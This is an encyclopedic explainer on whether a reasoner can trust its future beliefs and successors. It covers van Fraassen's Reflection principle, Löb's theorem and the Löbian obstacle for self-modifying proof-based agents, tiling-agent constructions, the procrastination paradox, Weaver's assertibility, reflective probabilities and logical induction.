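# Can a reasoner trust its own future beliefs and successors?

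## What does it mean for a reasoner to trust itself?

In logic and decision theory, a reasoner trusts itself when it relies on the conclusions or choices of its later self, which it cannot yet predict. People do this all the time. For example, someone who plans a drive to an unfamiliar city chooses the route in advance and leaves the lane changes for later. Theorists of self-trust study when such reliance is reasonable, and whether a reasoner can even state it without contradicting itself. The literature includes work by philosophers of probability and by researchers on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI researchers ask whether a system that can rewrite its own program would keep pursuing its original goal.

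In the basic case, an agent with a goal can either start work today with the methods it has, or first improve its own program and leave the work to tomorrow's smarter version. That version will probably do better, provided that it still pursues the same goal and reasons soundly. The agent would like to check both conditions, but it cannot do so by working out everything the smarter version will think, because if it could do that today, it would not need the improvement.

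### An agent inside its world

Traditional models of rational choice leave this difficulty out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why by comparing two imaginary characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that weighs every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it weighs contains AIXI.

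Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on. Since she is smaller than that world, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. She has no room for even one complete hypothesis, so she does not fit the usual account of learning, in which a reasoner starts with many complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so she can alter her own parts, build tools, or build another agent.

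Demski and Garrabrant write that for such an agent, the future self is "just another part of the environment". They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same. Here, "successor" therefore means any agent that another agent builds to pursue its goal, including the builder's own later or modified self.

Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting problem robust delegation. The initial agent has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what the successor will look like, but the successor has the advantage of being far more intelligent. They compare the problem to royal succession and to founding an organisation that should keep its purpose after its founders have gone. An agent may not understand its own goal well enough to write it out in full. Even if it does, a complete set of instructions would defeat the purpose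 of delegating, which is to have the successor learn things and use skills that the initial agent lacks.

Standard Bayesian decision theory gives little help because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its later self will act rationally, it also knows which policy that self will follow, so it never has to trust that self without predicting it. An embedded agent has limited time and memory. It can have its successor's full program and still not know what the program will output, because finding out would require the computation it wants to delegate.

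### The Vingean principle

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, trusted a reasoner whose thoughts they could not foresee. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have known the moves. They could still expect the program to win. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection*, their understanding of how it searched through possible moves and replies gave them a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. The stronger they thought the program was, the more confident they could be that it would win, and the less confident they could be about its next move.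 Their confidence was fallible, since Kasparov had won the 1996 match.

A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's every move by doing its calculations with pencil and paper. That is correct, so the argument depends on a shortage of time and computing power, which is normal for an embedded agent.

In their 2013 paper on self-modifying agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this observation into a requirement called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent must justify its trust in a successor without predicting the successor's particular thoughts and actions. In a formal theory, this means the agent may base its approval on general statements, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have established that the action serves the goal", but not on a list of the actions themselves.

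The principle also applies over very short periods. A chess player who decides to think for another minute does not know what they will think of, but they would not bother if they expected to spend that minute trying to lose.

### Trust in choices and in probabilities

An agent can trust its later self's proofs, probabilities or choices. Trusting proofs means accepting "if I prove φ, then φ" for any statement φ. Trusting later probabilities means letting the degree of belief the agent expects to have tomorrow guide its degree of belief today. Trusting later choices means being content to leave tomorrow's decisions to whoever will be making them.

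For choices, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) propose in *Understanding Trust* that one agent trusts another when, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. They stress that trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. An agent that cannot change its later self trusts that self trivially. They say a design tiles when agents of that design do not want to change it in their later selves, and tiling theorems state conditions under which this holds.

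A reasoner can trust its future beliefs without trusting its future choices. Suppose an agent would benefit from a credible threat to retaliate if a partner breaks a contract. It may expect its later self to be fully informed about the breach and therefore to see that retaliating would now only do it harm, and so not retaliate. The agent then has good reason to bind its later self to the threat, even though it trusts that self's beliefs.

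For probabilities, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an exact rule in 1984, the Reflection principle. Write P₀ for an agent's probabilities now and P₁ for its probabilities at some later time. The principle requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Under the principle, my probability for A now, on the supposition that my later probability for A will be r, should be r. My present probability should therefore equal the average of my possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If I think there is a one-third chance that tomorrow I will give rain a probability of 0.9, and a two-thirds chance that I will give it 0.3, then today I should give it 0.5. An agent that satisfies the principle treats its future self as an expert, as Briggs (2009) puts it in *Distorted Reflection*.

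Van Fraassen's first argument for the principle was about betting. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its probability for A will be 0.8 tomorrow, but today its probability for A, given that this happens, is only 0.5. A bookmaker pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, with the sale cancelled if tomorrow's probability is not 0.8. If it is 0.8, the agent will consider 80 cents a fair price and buy the ticket back, so the bookmaker gains 30 cents whether or not A is true. Today the bookmaker also makes a side bet with the agent at even odds, losing 15 cents if tomorrow's probability is 0.8 and winning 15 cents if it is not. The bookmaker is now certain to gain 15 cents, even though the agent considered each bet fair when making it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

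In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wants to rest the case on bets. He describes a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, although by his own manual every possible overnight update will bring the figure below 20 per cent. We can see that something is wrong with this forecast without considering any bets. Van Fraassen draws from the example a principle weaker than the equation above, requiring only that a present opinion lie within the range of opinions one may later hold.

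Both versions give the wrong result when the agent expects its judgment to get worse. Briggs collects the standard counterexamples. In one, due to William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti. You know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on one evening in ten, so your later probability for having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires you to adopt 0.1 now, with the plate in front of you. So does the weaker principle, since 0.1 is the only later opinion you expect. In David Christensen's example, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Your future confidence is no evidence that you can. Even some chance of such a lapse is enough to cause a conflict with the principle.

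The usual repair is to require trust in the later self only under certain conditions. Spohn (2023) holds that the later self counts as an expert only if it is better informed, which forgetting, drugs and prejudice can all prevent. Briggs makes the condition precise by saying that an agent should obey Reflection if it is certain that it will receive true evidence and conditionalise on it, which means that its new probability for A will be its old probability for A given that evidence. This qualified principle follows from the probability axioms and some idealising assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own present probabilities and that the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another. On this account, an agent that breaks the unqualified principle because it expects to forget something has consistent beliefs, even though the bookmaker profits from its self-doubt. Briggs adds that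 an agent almost certain that it will conditionalise should come close to obeying Reflection.

This repair seems right for Talbott's diner, but it does not cover an agent that is about to become smarter. Much of what that agent will learn is the results of calculations, and conditionalising cannot represent this kind of learning because an ordinary probability function already gives every mathematical theorem probability 1. A theory of trust for such an agent needs probabilities that change as it reasons. Logical inductors, which assign changing probabilities to logical sentences, are the main attempt to supply them.

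### Trust in proofs: Löb's theorem

An agent's trust in its later self seems safest when the later self has proved its beliefs from axioms the agent already accepts. But the agent runs into trouble when it tries to state this trust within the theory it uses for its proofs.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by fixed rules. Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "this is a proof of φ" becomes a statement of arithmetic about two numbers. So for every sentence φ there is a sentence of arithmetic, □φ, which is true exactly when some number codes a PA proof of φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ, which can occur in a PA proof, from the claim that PA proves φ, which we make about PA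 from outside.

Confidence in PA's proofs can now be expressed as a collection of sentences, □φ → φ for each sentence φ, which logicians call a soundness schema. Anyone who thinks that PA proves only truths will accept all of these sentences, but PA itself does not prove them all. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* calls this PA's "problem of self-trust".

Martin Löb published the decisive result in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Let T be PA or a stronger theory whose axioms a computer could list, and let □ now mean provability in T. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

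The proof needs a self-referring sentence and three facts about provability. Gödel's coding guarantees a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", or in symbols □L → φ. The first fact is that if T proves a sentence X, then T proves □X. The second is that T proves □X → □□X. The third is that T proves that whenever X and X → Y are both provable, so is Y. The argument runs as follows.

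1. Suppose, reasoning inside T, that L is provable. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, the sentence □L → φ is provable too.
2. If L is provable, then □L is also provable. Put together with step 1, this makes φ provable. So T proves □L → □φ.
3. By the hypothesis of the theorem, T proves □φ → φ. Hence T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and with step 3 it proves φ.

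Step 3 is the first to use the assumption that a proof of φ would be reliable. The earlier steps hold for any φ, true or false, and this one assumption is enough to turn the circle into a proof of φ.

A theory can prove □φ → φ for some sentences φ without assuming in general that what it proves is true. Levine's example is a program named FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can find a PA proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other, and let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". PA can prove from the code that if φ has a PA proof, both programs will cooperate. This is □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and the two programs do cooperate.

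For most sentences no such special reason exists, and the theorem then limits what a theory can prove. A consistent theory proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. If it proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, it would prove every sentence, including contradictions.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, though it is some twenty years older. Take φ to be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is refutable, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore "cannot prove that the system itself is consistent" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

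None of this is a reason to doubt PA. Someone who accepts its axioms as true of the natural numbers has good grounds to accept the soundness schema too, although the theorem shows that the schema goes beyond what PA proves. A person can accept the schema informally, but an agent that acts only on what its theory proves cannot. Such an agent therefore cannot endorse in general the proofs of a successor that uses the same theory. This limitation is called the Löbian obstacle.

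### Tarski's theorem

The schema is an awkward way to express trust because it consists of infinitely many sentences. A single sentence saying that everything T proves is true would be more natural. To state it, the language of T needs a formula True that applies to the code numbers of sentences, and T should prove, for every sentence φ, that φ is equivalent to "φ is true". Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory strong enough to code its own sentences has such a formula. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers his theorem in the same chapter as Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and the two share their main device.

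The reason is the liar paradox. If the formula existed, the coding would provide a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to "λ is not true". But T would also prove that λ is equivalent to "λ is true", which contradicts the first equivalence.

The paradox disappears when "provable" replaces "true". A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is unprovable in a consistent theory T, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that one can see from outside T that the sentence is true. This creates no contradiction, because T does not in general prove that a sentence holds if it is provable. An agent that reasons in T can therefore express "provable", but without a general guarantee that what is provable is true. It cannot express "true", which would carry that guarantee. If the agent moves to a richer language that defines truth for the language of T, it can state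 its trust in T as a single sentence, but it again has no definition of truth for the language it now reasons in.

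## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not fully trust an equal successor?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their setup, an agent A1 has a goal G and takes an action only after proving, in a theory such as PA, that the action achieves G. A1's possible actions include building another agent, A0, which has the same goal and follows the same rule.

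In one of their examples, the goal G is for two registers to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. A1 could work out for itself that 2 and 6 satisfy G and write them to the registers. Suppose it instead considers building A0 and letting A0 choose the numbers. Building A0 is an action like any other, so A1 must first prove that doing so achieves G.

### The missing step

By reading A0's program, A1 can prove a general statement about it:

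For every action b, if A0 takes b, then A0's theory proves that b achieves G.

But A1 needs a different statement:

For every action b, if A0 takes b, then b achieves G.

To conclude that A0's action will achieve G, A1 needs to know for every action b that if A0's theory proves that b achieves G, then b does achieve G. (A1 must also know that A0 will do something, which we can take for granted here.) The first requirement is part of the soundness schema for A0's theory. If A0 uses the same theory T as A1, then by Löb's theorem T can prove this part only if it also proves that every action achieves G, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers.

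A1 cannot be sure, for example, that A0 will not write 3 and 5. For that, A1 would have to prove in T that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12. Since T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, a proof that it is would make T inconsistent. A1 would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A1 can easily see that 3 and 5 are the wrong numbers, but it cannot rule out that A0 will find a proof that they are right.

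The obstacle also arises for agents without an all-or-nothing goal. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default policy and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The agent takes an action suggested by the component only if the suggestion comes with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who believes that the agent's theory is sound can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default policy. But the agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design. If its theory supported the argument, then by Löb's theorem the theory would also prove that the successor's default policy is the worst possible policy.

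### Successors with weaker theories

A1 can approve A0 if A0 uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA or ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory). Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that it is safe to build a successor that uses T₆. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times. After that it uses T₀, and the argument no longer applies.

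Starting with a stronger theory does not solve the problem. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite numbers, beginning with a theory T_ω that contains every Tₙ. But an agent that uses T_ω must choose a particular n for its successor, and only finitely many successors can follow. The same happens from any starting point, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite, is finite.

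The agent also loses some theorems at each handover. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones by a fixed rule. For any given height, PA proves that the player will beat every hydra of that height, however badly they play, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. The next theory up does, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height, and its schema lets it conclude from this that the player wins at every height. If an agent that uses this stronger theory builds a successor that uses PA, the successor cannot prove that statement.

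### The three principles behind the obstacle

The obstacle arises only if we require three things at once. One is the Vingean principle, which says that A1 must approve A0 without predicting its particular actions. If we dropped this requirement, A1 could run A0's program in advance, see that it will write 2 and 6, and prove that these numbers are right, without having to trust A0's proofs.

Another is the tiling principle, under which agents should be able to approve successors very similar to themselves. The announcement of the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls the result a repeating pattern. Without this principle, we could accept the weaker and weaker theories just described.

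The third requirement is the naturalistic principle, that an agent should reason about itself and its successors as parts of the world, by the standards it applies to everything else. Without it, the designers could give the agent a rule that its later versions are reliable. AIXI has such a rule, since it assumes, as Fallenstein and Soares note, that its future versions will maximise expected utility. That is reasonable for an agent whose program cannot change. But if an agent can rewrite its program, the reliability of the next version depends on what the agent writes, so the agent has to reason about it.

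### An endless chain of theories

The draft contains two repairs that keep all three principles, at least formally. The first replaces the countdown with an endless sequence of theories, T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on. Each consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next. An agent that uses T–0 can then build one that uses T–1, which can build one that uses T–2, and no theory contains its own soundness schema.

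In this simple form the theories are inconsistent. They all follow the same pattern, so T–0 can prove that raising every index in a T–0 proof by one gives a proof in T–1. If T–0 proves φ, then T–1 proves φ too, and by the schema φ is true. This argument can be carried out within T–0, so T–0 proves its own soundness and, by Löb's theorem, every statement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by letting T–n use the soundness schema for the next theory only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular n, T–n can confirm this condition by decoding n. The check always succeeds if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so each agent can approve the next. But to raise all the indices in a proof, T–0 would need to prove that the condition holds for every n. That would amount to a proof that ZF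 is consistent, which T–0 does not have.

The proof that T–0 is consistent starts by assuming that it is not. If T–0 proved a contradiction, one of its axioms would have to be false. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom would have to come from the schema. This would mean that the condition holds for n = 0 and that T–1 proves something false. The same reasoning applies to T–1, T–2 and so on, so the condition would hold for every n and ZF would be consistent. A modest extension of PA can carry out this argument. If T–0 were inconsistent, that extension would therefore prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

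The drawback is that T–0 proves something false. Assuming within T–0 that the condition holds for every n would permit the shift of indices and lead to a contradiction. T–0 therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Every agent in the chain believes this, although each can check any number we name and find that it does not code a contradiction.

Fallenstein and Soares report another infinite sequence of theories that avoids this defect, since all of its theories prove only truths. However, each theory has the schema for the next one only for statements that some checkable property holds of every number, such as "at every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world". This restricted schema covers many safety conditions, and Fallenstein and Soares show that it can also cover comparisons of expected utility if the agent discounts future rewards.

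### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

The second repair in the draft, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. It extends this theory with a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number and a weakened soundness schema: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ replaced by κ − 1.

An agent acting at time t requires a proof that all will go well until time t + κ. If κ is 0, the proof has to cover only the present moment. Its successor will act at time t + 1 and require a proof that all will go well until t + 1 + κ. The agent cannot assume that whatever its successor proves is true. But the weakened schema allows it to conclude that all will go well until t + 1 + (κ − 1), which equals t + κ, as required. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

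This theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new schema is vacuously true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the schema is true when κ is n + 1, because it asserts the truth of those theorems only with κ lowered to n. By induction, the theorems are true for every value of κ, so we can see from outside the theory that the guarantee covers a million steps as well as ten.

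The agent cannot see this. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, and nothing in its world corresponds to κ. We know what it means for an engineer to believe that a bridge will stand for fifty years, but it is much harder to say what it means to believe that the bridge will stand for κ years, where κ could be any number. So although the repair shows that a consistent theory can support an endless chain of equal successors, it does not give us a state of belief that a rational agent might have.

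*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, discusses whether an agent facing a hard decision could save effort by watching an exact copy of itself make the same decision and doing what the copy does. Even though the agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, an agent with parametric polymorphism would trust the copy about later decisions but not about the one it is making now.

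### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same program. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either outcome achieves the goal, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

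The procrastination paradox does not depend on the details of formal logic and requires only that the agent trust its later self enough. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system based on probabilities turned out to have almost the same fault. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it cannot prove that waiting will lead to a press, so it presses the button itself. They therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest patches "lead to inconsistency", while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

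The paradox affects only one of the draft's two repairs, T–n. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that agents using the T–n construction, which it calls Marcello's Waterfall, put off their goal forever, and that parametric polymorphism prevents this. The difference comes from soundness. If a theory's theorems are all true, it can prove that someone will press the button only if someone will. T–n proves falsehoods, so its agents can all prove that the button will get pressed even though none of them presses it. An agent with parametric polymorphism cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case its schema gives it no reason to rely on a successor, so it cannot prove that waiting is safe and presses the button itself.

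Another drawback of T–n is that the agent has to rewrite itself at every step, even when it has no improvement to make. This is because an agent that uses T–3 can approve a successor that uses T–4, but not one that still uses T–3.

### From every instance to the general statement

For the hydra game, PA proves that it has a proof for each height, but it does not prove the statement about all heights. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped to close such gaps with a theory that proves "A(n) holds for every n" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". Their draft claims that T–n has this property, which they call reflective coherence.

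In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) showed that a consistent theory S cannot be reflectively coherent if it contains PA and a computer could list its axioms. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S proves that every instance A(n) is provable in S, using an argument with two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms it, so A(n) is provable. If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S were reflectively coherent, it would also prove that A(n) holds for every n, which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency.

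T–n meets all of Weaver's conditions, so the draft's claim is wrong if "provable" means provable in T–n itself. But if T–n proves that every instance is provable in the next theory, it can use its schema for that theory to conclude that every instance holds. This weaker result lets an agent rely on its successor's theorems, but not on its own.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own proposal leaves the theory's proofs unchanged and changes the conditions under which the agent may act. He begins with cases simpler than building a successor. In one, an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems in the agent's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent learns only that A is provable. The agent has to check the proof line by line before it can act on A, even though it knows the check will succeed. In a similar problem from *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*,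 an agent that has run out of memory writes a difficult theorem in a notebook. A week later, it can conclude from the entry only that it once had a proof.

One could let the agent act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A. This solves the problem with the assistant, but the agent still cannot get from every instance to the general statement. It also does not help an agent that has proved "either A is true or A is provable" without knowing which. The agent also cannot ignore the word "provable" in whatever it proves. PA proves that if its consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Removing both mentions of provability turns this into the false claim that if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1.

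Weaver therefore adds the predicate "assertible" to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any fixed formal system. His axioms include the principles that if A is true then A is assertible, and that a general statement is assertible if every instance of it is. With one further axiom, that all the other axioms are assertible, the theory proves that each of its own theorems is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If its original arithmetical axioms are true, it never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

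The agent now gets one new rule of action. Whatever it may do on the basis of A, it may also do on the basis of "A is assertible". This handles the assistant's report, the general statement and the either-or case. For example, if every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, so the general statement is assertible and the agent may act on it.

Löb's theorem does not apply because Weaver leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true. He also gives up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences about assertibility. The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why both omissions are necessary. Weaver's theory refutes L without contradiction. If assertible sentences had to be true, the refutation would also prove that L is not assertible. This is L itself, so the theory would be inconsistent.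 With excluded middle, the theory would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

An agent of this kind acts as if its theory were sound but never proves the theory sound. The assurance of soundness comes from the designers who gave the agent its rule. This seems acceptable for an agent that consults an assistant or its own notes, since the designers already believe in the theory.

Weaver acknowledges that his rule does not solve the original problem of A1 and A0. A1 has to approve in advance every action that A0 might take. A0 may act because G is assertible, or because it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on, and A1 does not know how many layers there will be. Weaver suggests that the successor should only prove theorems and leave the acting to the original agent. For successors that do act, he offers a construction in which the first agent may act if it can prove that G is assertible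 k₁ layers deep, the second if G is assertible k₂ layers deep, and so on, with each k one smaller than the last. Ordinary natural numbers cannot go down by one forever, but it is still consistent to assume that such a sequence exists, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the k's. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard, as he does the two in the draft, and thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard one.

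### Weaker axioms for belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same obstacle in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. These logics usually include positive introspection, the principle that anyone who believes φ also believes that they believe it. For agents that can think about self-referential sentences, this principle makes Löb's theorem hold for belief. Adding the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction then makes the logic inconsistent. Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and requires instead that an agent believe φ only if, as far as it can tell, it might know φ.

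Ahrenbach's logic still allows a contradiction, because it keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore, the agent does not know M. But this is M itself, so we have proved M, and by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it does not use positive introspection. It affects Ahrenbach's account of knowledge but not his account of belief, because beliefs need not be true.

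Even a consistent version would not help A1, because A1's beliefs are the theorems of T, and positive introspection for theorems is one of the three facts about provability used to prove Löb's theorem. A1 could drop positive introspection only if it stopped basing its beliefs on proofs in a theory like PA.

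## Can a reasoner with probabilities trust its future beliefs?

An agent that acts on proofs can rely on its successor only if it can prove that the successor's theorems are true, while an agent that acts on probabilities can rely on a successor that it expects to be right most of the time. But to trust its later self even this much, the second agent must have beliefs about its own probabilities, and self-referring sentences can cause problems for those beliefs too.

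### Knowing one's own probabilities

Tarski's theorem prevents a consistent theory from defining truth for its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that assigning probabilities to sentences avoids this limit. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, and little is lost if some sentences get probabilities between 0 and 1.

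Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). Its language includes a symbol for P, so it also gives probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It knows these to any desired precision. For all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.62, for example, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it need not be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.62.

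The sentence H, "my probability for H is below 0.3", shows why the system cannot always know the exact value. If P(H) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(H) is below 0.3 and therefore that H is true, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(H) is above 0.3 and therefore that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. The only value left is 0.3. If the system knew that P(H) was exactly 0.3, it would again conclude that H is false. But it knows only that P(H) is extremely close to 0.3, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to P(H) being slightly lower. This difference must be infinitesimal, because the system is certain that P(H) lies within every interval around 0.3, however narrow.

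The result shows that such a P exists but gives no way to calculate it. Each candidate P has a set of consistent probability assignments that are certain of every true interval statement about P. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, shows that for some P of this kind a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on each probability, though this does not tell us how close the current guess is.

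### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose Löb's theorem still held when we replaced "φ is provable" with "I give φ a probability of at least 0.9". A reasoner could then be certain that "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ is true" only for sentences φ it was already certain of.

The contradiction 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The system gives 0 = 1 probability 0, and is certain that this probability is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. Löb's theorem would require the system to be certain that 0 = 1, which it is not. PA cannot take the corresponding first step, because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

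The usual proof of Löb's theorem does not work for probabilities because it needs the fact that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. In the probabilistic version, if P(X) is at least 0.9, the system is certain only that P(X) is greater than 0.899, or 0.8999, and so on, and this small loss of precision is enough to block the proof.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. However, Löb's theorem also lets two copies of FairBot cooperate, and the paper notes as a disadvantage that this argument does not carry over directly to programs that act on probabilities.

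P is a single, finished set of probabilities, so the system has no later beliefs to trust. The absence of an obstacle therefore does not show that a reasoner can trust its future beliefs. To have later beliefs, a reasoner needs probabilities that change as it calculates.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.7 on day n, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.7, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ that day for 70 cents.

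The reasoner receives proved sentences gradually from a program called the deductive process, which publishes a finite list of them each day and never withdraws any. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner also has to assign probabilities to sentences that the process will publish much later or never.

Traders try to profit from these prices. A trader is a program that produces a plan each day for buying and selling shares. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n². The size of its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can change an order only slightly.

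We judge a trader by its net worth under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is logically compatible with what the deductive process has published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these labellings but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

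Suppose, for example, that the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share every day. If the deductive process published 1 + 1 = 2 on day 100, the trader would have risked about $50 by then, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day at no further risk. A trader can even profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then one share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1.

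The criterion weakens the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. Only a logically omniscient agent can meet the full requirement, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't can win money from the agent. A logical inductor may lose money in this way, but no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount from it.

Unlike the 2013 result, this one comes with an algorithm. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders, all with limited budgets, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gains stay below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

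Such prices exist because the traders' orders change continuously with the price. If a trader with continuous orders buys at some prices and sells at others, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. Without continuity, there may be no such price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price.

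The criterion leads to high prices for theorems before they are proved. Suppose a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, even if their proofs are extremely long. Then the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy one of these theorems at a low price and profit when it is proved.

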